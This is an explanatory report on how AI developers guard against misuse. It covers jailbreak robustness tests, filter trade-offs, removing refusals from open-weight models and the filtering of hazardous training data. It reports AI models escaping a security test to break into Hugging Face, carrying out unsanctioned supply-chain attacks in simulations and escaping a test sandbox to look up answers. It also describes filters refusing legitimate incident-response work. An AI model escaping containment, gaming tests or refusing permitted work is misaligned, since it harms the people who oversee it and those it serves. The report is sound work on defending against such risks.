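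AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a fully autonomous system that writes formal specifications for system software, and *SpecAgent* (2026) does something similar for C programs. Both start from existing code, which gives the AI a lot of evidence about what the programmers intended. No such code exists for "harmful advice". An AI could propose definitions and find awkward cases, but people would still have to choose a definition, and their choice may affect people who have never used the assistant. Faster proofs therefore do little for general assistants, where the bottleneck is the specification and the world model.

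### Certified systems in a world with uncertified ones

A safety certificate covers only the system it was issued for. If a certified assistant refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can download an uncertified one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to enforce this through hardware. Programs would carry proofs that they meet agreed rules, and powerful chips would not run any program without one. Chip factories, DNA synthesis machines and drones would also check proofs, so that a terrorist planning a biological attack would be blocked at every stage. They claim that this could "eliminate misuse", even of models that anyone can download. The conclusion follows if every powerful chip checks proofs, nobody can tamper with the check, and the rules cover all misuse. But the powerful chips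 already in use don't check proofs, and governments would have to agree on the rules and enforce them. The third condition raises the problem of specification again, because a chip cannot block programs that assist fraud unless someone has formally defined assisting fraud.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans partly because such agreement looks unlikely. Its Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024, aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it would stop funding specialised AI for this work, since ordinary leading models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA did not conclude that gatekeepers are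 impossible to build, but Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on them has become less likely. The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Verified software can protect its owner without any such agreement. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It would protect a water company that installed it against the attacks its proof covers, whichever AI model the attacker used. There is good evidence that this can work. In an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. Those proofs took so much labour that few others could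 produce them, but AI is now reducing the work required. Attackers can also use bug-finding tools, but they cannot find a class of bugs that has been proved absent. Hatfield-Dodds favours such software but warns that it cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, because people will go on using machine learning wherever it outperforms conventional programs.

Even here, the protection covers only what the specification rules out. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a criminal who has obtained an employee's password with a phishing email has valid credentials, so a computer that met this specification perfectly would let the criminal in.

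## How well do controls work while the developer runs the model?

Nobody can yet prove that a general assistant is safe, so companies that host one combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Extra safeguards therefore help most when they use different information.

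### What each layer can detect

Some developers check who a user is before giving them access to riskier functions. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic invites people whose defensive security work keeps triggering its filters to apply for verification. This check reveals little about what a person intends, and a thief using someone else's account would pass it.

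The model itself can refuse a request. Developers train it to do so with examples of suitable responses, or by having people or another AI system score its answers, as Clifford explains. The model can draw on all its knowledge and the whole conversation, so it may detect a suspicious combination of questions. But it normally can't access the user's other conversations, and training it to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse some harmless ones too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, which gives the model a little of the company's information about the user.

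Anthropic checks requests and answers with smaller AI systems, trained on data it writes to match a set of rules about what to allow. These filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they may block a request because of text the user never typed. OpenAI has added filters that read the model's internal activity, as Ball and colleagues recommended. A developer can retrain a filter without changing the model, but a filter cannot detect a purpose that the user has kept out of the conversation.

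After the model has answered, the developer can look for patterns across many requests. A user who repeatedly sets off a filter might get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban, though the ban works only until the person opens another account. Monitoring can uncover a project that someone has divided into innocent-looking questions, and it shows the developer which weaknesses attackers are using. But it comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it can intrude on the privacy of honest users.

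As a last resort, the developer can switch off a hosted model, which stops all misuse but also all legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example from June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from using the company's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

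### How hard the safeguards are to break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with their developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests and yield answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

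The effort required to break these controls has grown, however. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

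Seven hours is only about one working day for an expert, and other people may be able to copy the jailbreak in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. The 40-fold increase also comes from a single pair of models, and it does not mean that successful attacks became 40 times rarer.

AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, and a model that resisted attacks in biology was often easier to break on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably better protected either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them. In February 2026, AISI reported that it could still produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended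 systems.

The cost of getting past a model's safeguards varies widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of less than $300 per model. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

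These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, so an expert might spend much less. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and does not treat a good result as proof of security. Even $14,000 would be a small expense for a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who cannot break Fable 5 can also try a less protected model, if it is capable enough for the task.

Anthropic reports that it knew of no universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model at the end of June 2026, but it thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test before the launch.

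Much now depends on these safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it broadly, with stronger protections.

On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 99.5% chance of getting past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals at least once, and a 59% chance with Astra. The attempts would still have to get past the filters, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests despite the model's own low refusal rate in OpenAI's.

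Jailbreak tests do not measure whether a model will cause harm without a malicious user. Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but AISI reported in September 2026 that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or services the target relies on. Checking users does not help when the user is honest, and trained refusals depend on the model's own judgement, but developers can still filter and monitor what the model does. OpenAI says it monitors all internal use of Astra and similar models, including the models' written reasoning.

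### The cost of a stricter filter

Tests of how well safeguards resist attack also don't measure how much the safeguards harm legitimate users. Suppose a developer receives a billion requests, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 harmful requests and about a million legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
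|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

The filter misses 10 harmful requests and blocks about a million legitimate ones. It classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of those it blocks is harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is so low that even a tiny error rate among legitimate requests produces far more false alarms than there are harmful requests. Employees could not easily review the blocked requests by hand, since at one minute each the work would take eight people a year.

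Many filters score each request and block those above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. The invented figures below show how this trade-off might look for the same billion requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
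|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 million |
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 10 million |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 900,000 more legitimate ones, or 10,000 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops only nine more and blocks another 9 million, or a million for each. If a wrongful block wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time, this second step costs $100,000 per harmful request stopped. That would be an absurd amount to spend on stopping a scam email, but it could be cheap for stopping a request for help with a biological weapon.

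In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Anthropic had found that the marginal risk was low, because every other model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could apply the filter for all users at once.

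An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. A virologist or a security engineer might set off the filter several times a day, while a novelist may never do so. This makes it harder to use bans fairly, since repeated flags may come from an attacker or from someone who works to prevent attacks.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic designed the release of Fable 5 to make false alarms less disruptive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its filters flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The user saw a notice about the switch.

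If the developer switches a flagged request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, an honest user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. The developer can therefore reasonably flag many more requests. Opus has its own safeguards, but an attacker can still get any help they allow, because the switch withholds only the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus lacks.

Anthropic deliberately set the filters to flag many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of use:

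| Kind of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
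| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

In penetration testing, security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate high-risk work differs from crime only in its context, namely who is doing it and with whose authorisation. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about phishing emails. These filters cover phishing that delivers malware, but not scams with no malware or other cyber element.

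In biology, the safety margin initially covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company preferred this to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months. Harmful and beneficial biology work can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. But the filter also caught people who wanted help with their lab results or symptoms.

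In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut switches in biology by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

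The scheme preserved most of Fable 5's range of uses. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch to a weaker model. But the scheme still heavily affects a few professions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design often go to a weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend any Fable model, including the later Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development. It also tells users to expect frequent switches in routine cybersecurity work.

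Attackers may also get more from the weaker model over time. By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better at biology than Opus 4.8, though less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Bengio and colleagues' warning about a moving baseline applies here too.

### When safeguards block the defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agents had done.

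Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company first tried leading commercial models for its analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers. With the model's help, it did in hours what would usually take days. This setup also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and other credentials in it, inside the company.

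Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* they were Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the refusals were mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, because Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign uses that it does not intend its filters to block. The log may have caused the refusals. It was full of the attackers' commands, and a filter that checks everything the model reads could react to those commands even when the user only wants to understand them.

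Hugging Face pointed out that no usage policy restrained the attacker, while safeguards obstructed its own investigation. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. One incident can't support much more than that. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals, and it was unusually well placed to switch to a local model because it works with open-weight models every day. A hospital under attack might lack the hardware and staff to do the same.

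Better user checks could reduce such mistakes, as long as defenders pass them before they need help. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. No one has to apply to use GLM-5.2. Once Hugging Face had downloaded it, no outside company could block the investigation, but no outside company can stop an attacker from using a downloaded copy either.

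## What control is left once anyone can download the model?

Because Hugging Face had its own copy of GLM-5.2, it could finish its investigation without anyone's permission. Attackers who download an open-weight model don't need permission either, and the developer loses most of the controls that a host has. The developer can't see people's requests, so it can't notice a suspicious pattern or ban an account. It can fix a weakness in a new version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. A host can also put a hidden mark in everything its model produces so that others can recognise the output as AI-made, but people who run their own copy can leave the mark out.

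The developer can still forbid harmful uses in the model's licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that this achieves much, citing reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A licence may give a developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but it is little use against an anonymous criminal.

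The only safeguards that travel with every copy are those that training has built into the weights, and users can change the weights.

### Why trained refusals come off

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. A much shorter stage, fine-tuning, then teaches it how to respond to people, including what to refuse, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research saying that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Anyone with the weights can remove this wrapper by training the model further to answer the requests it was taught to refuse.

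Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI gave a version of it further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and that it could still answer difficult science questions about as well as before.

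Honest users can remove refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken the safety training without noticing, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. Developers can publish a separate filter with the weights, but users don't have to run it. Tse and colleagues still recommend such filters because they prevent accidents and give honest companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

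### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker cannot uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological threats.

Their filter starts with a list of words common in such texts, like "pathogen". More than 91% of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, can then sort the remaining documents into those to keep and those to remove. For pretraining, the researchers skipped this second check and dropped every document the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the second check only in the final stage of training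 for one version. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. The answers are harmless, but getting them right indicates knowledge that could contribute to a threat. A model can do well with little knowledge of biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess, and added a harder format that never shows the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on unrelated subjects they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

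The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology texts, in about 10,000 steps that each adjusted the weights slightly. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This is a much better result than refusal training can offer, but the attack was small compared with what a serious group could carry out. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion each model was trained on. The experiment doesn't show how well the filtered models would resist an attack 100 times as large. The filtered models were also far smaller than leading models. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8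 trillion weights, about 400 times as many. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

A more basic limit of filtering is that users can supply the missing information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model did well when it received the relevant summary with each question. The researchers deliberately made the questions trivial for anyone holding the summary, so the result shows that the model can read text that wasn't in its training data, but not that it can turn a difficult paper into a working plan. They add that when a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. A person could find a paper that way, but a novice may still need help to understand it.

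A weaker form of filtering had no clear effect at OpenAI. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found similar scores in biology. This is compatible with the result from stronger filtering, because half of a large collection may still contain nearly every fact at least once. To keep a model ignorant of a subject, a developer probably has to remove almost everything about it.

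### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers try to make a finished model harder to retrain. In one method, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to keep its normal internal activity for harmless text but produce very different activity for dangerous text, so that it can no longer process the dangerous text properly. A related method attacks the model's internal activity during this training to make the safeguard more resistant to interference.

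O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with data filtering. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, and circuit breaking did better on some of the multiple-choice questions. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models, even on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. This supports the idea that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite a similar result for "unlearning", which aims to delete knowledge from a trained model. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best unlearning methods.

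Circuit breaking can make up for filtering's failure to stop a model from using information in its prompt. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

Other methods are at an earlier stage. Developers might store a dangerous ability in a separate module during training and publish the model without that module, or encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with permission. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far shown the module method only at small scale, and that nobody has demonstrated the encryption method on a leading model.

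### Can a developer filter out hacking?

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skills of a model it was about to make freely available. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related texts in the training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both included.

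The comparison used the company's own test, which is based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models:

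| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Removing the data lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Even that may overstate the effect. All four scores are consistent with a test of only 21 tasks, though there may have been more. If there were 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

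Maier explains that Moonshot doesn't want open weights to extend what the most capable AI can do in cyberattacks, so its case for releasing K3.1 Pro doesn't depend on having made the model harmless. In the company's view, closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking. Moonshot adds that the model helps defenders, such as people who check old code that seldom gets a security review. By its own figures, the removal kept K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's model, so on this test an attacker gained nothing that another open-weight model didn't already offer.

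AISI has since tested the model on a harder task, carrying out multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) calls Kimi the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on these networks. On the simplest one, a small network with basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

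AISI's comparison shows that Kimi still had a strong hacking ability after Moonshot's filtering, but not how much the filtering achieved. Ten attempts are also too few to say which model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, while Kimi refused nothing as released. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

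These results make Kimi's lag behind the best closed models less reassuring. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for trusted partners, so an open-weight model can be months behind the frontier and still give attackers abilities they could previously get only by breaking a host's safeguards.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. Many dangerous facts about a virus come from experiments, and a model that has never read the results can't deduce them from general principles. The texts that report them also use unusual words that a filter can find. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to understand what a program does and notice where it goes wrong, which is also how programmers fix bugs. A developer can therefore delete every text about attacks and still teach most of this skill through ordinary programming. According to Maier, Moonshot had not set out to train a hacker, and the ability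 arose from broad training on code. Much of the specific information an attacker needs is also in the target's own code, which the model can read during the attack. Moonshot's test supplied that code, so a model could do well without having memorised anything about the flaw.

When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, the model hardly improved. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. If these weaknesses held the model back, any training that makes a model a more persistent and careful programmer may also make it a better hacker. To prevent that, a developer would have to give up some abilities that most customers want.

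### Testing the worst case before release

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so its behaviour at release is a poor guide to what it will eventually do. Developers can try to find out more by attacking the model themselves before release, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. They imagined an expert attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing to retrain it. They removed the model's refusals, then trained the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

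Retraining made the model substantially better at biology, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it learned to search the web better. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's leading open-weight model with web access. It was worse than o3 at hacking, and no model, including o3, completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

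Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get out of those models and probably overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools fairly simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the texts they had filtered out of pretraining. They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but an attacker can fail that often on a private copy of the software without being noticed.

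A worst-case test can prove that a model is dangerous, but it can't set an upper limit on what attackers will ever do with it, because better tools and training methods may appear years after release, when the weights will still be available. The test also prevents harm only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

### Staged release and the role of hosts

A developer can release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and look for problems while it can still withdraw access. Each stage also gives defenders some time to prepare. This protection ends when the developer releases the weights, so its value depends on how long the earlier stages last and whether anyone uses them to check the model.

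Moonshot left little time for an outside evaluation of K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. It offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. AISI published its results on 8 December, too late to affect the decision to release the weights. A developer could instead agree to wait for an outside evaluation, although this would delay its release in a competitive market.

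Some developers give the weights only to approved researchers. This lets outsiders examine the model without making it available to everyone, but if a single recipient leaks the weights, anyone can download them.

After release, most of the remaining control lies with other companies that distribute or run the model. Sites such as Hugging Face, which distribute the weights, can remove versions that someone has altered for harmful purposes. Cloud services, which run the model for customers who lack the hardware, can check customers' identities, filter requests and monitor use, much as the original developer could have. Tse and colleagues see these companies as the main place left for controls, and describe techniques for identifying which model an altered copy comes from.

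Cloud services matter most for the largest models. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any ordinary computer's memory, so most users have to rent access or machines. But these controls work only if companies choose or are required to apply them. Faisal notes that AISI used Kimi through an online service, where a host could have screened the requests, and the model still refused none of them. A criminal can also switch to a less careful host, and a well-funded group can buy its own machines. Distributors also have trouble applying controls. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. The techniques for tracing such copies can be defeated with some effort.

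### A wider safety margin

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should be more cautious before releasing a model because so little control remains afterward. Their November 2026 framework comes jointly from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models. It asks developers to consider what a model could do if a skilled, well-funded attacker retrained it, who might use it, where people might run it, and how well society could absorb the harm. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to release openly.

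Suppose a host's safeguards stop nine out of ten harmful uses of a model. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, ten times as many harmful uses succeed. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer could publish only a model whose misuse does a tenth as much damage on average. The margin should therefore be wide for abilities whose misuse hosts can usually block, but it can be narrow where anyone can already get past the safeguards with a simple jailbreak, because publishing the weights then removes little protection.

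The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, even altered versions of the model pose an acceptable risk, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as releasing the model in stages, limiting access to approved users or keeping the model on a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't undo the release, so hosts and the rest of society have to respond.

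The framework leaves the hardest decisions to judgement, with no formula for combining its four considerations and no figure for how much wider the margin should be. Two developers could apply it to Kimi K3.1 Pro and reach different conclusions. It also recommends lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, models with the same level of danger will fall further behind it and qualify for lighter testing. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review their thresholds as risks accumulate.

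They leave out the risk of AI systems escaping human control because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But their reason for a wide margin seems to apply here too. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a test's answers online. When a hosted model does something like this, its developer can retrain it or switch it off for everyone. Copies of an open-weight model keep the same tendency until each user replaces them. However, outside researchers can examine an open model's weights for such tendencies, which they can't do with most closed models.

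### What openness gives in return

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it, which is one of the main benefits of doing so. They can look for biases and security flaws, check whether the developer's claims are true, and test attacks under the same conditions as a real attacker. Some safety research, including much of the work on how models function internally, requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what removing the data had changed.

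Open weights also let people use AI without sending their data to anyone. A hospital can analyse patient records on its own computers. A research station can use a model without an internet connection, and users can adapt a model to a language or profession that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let smaller companies and poorer countries build on advanced AI without training it themselves, which reduces the power of the few companies that can train it.

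The scale of these benefits is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models in particular. They found signs of wide use, such as nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier. Many of these projects probably don't need a frontier model, so withholding the most dangerous models wouldn't affect them.

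A more limited release could preserve some of the benefits. Approved researchers can examine a model that the public cannot download, although the developer then decides who gets to check its work. Private use and independence are harder to preserve, because users need a copy that works without the developer's consent. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, every customer lost access at once. Nobody can cut off people who have downloaded an open-weight model. This protects criminals as well as hospitals and foreign governments from decisions made in Washington or San Francisco.

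## How long do restrictions delay misuse, and whom do they delay?

Keeping a model's weights private delays misuse only until attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere, most simply by downloading a newer open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay for hacking by matching open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

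### Four to seven months in hacking

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit experts with more than ten years of it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

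On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also save money. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did worse on the network. These prices exclude the attacker's time and the cost of getting into a network. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

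The simulated networks had no active defenders, and a model could set off alarms without penalty. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. It did not try to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than their scores suggest. The study covers only hacking and does not measure how far open-weight models trail in biology.

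Another test that month made the gap look much wider. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Models had to turn each flaw into a working attack and got partial credit for progress. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The US models took full control of the software in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

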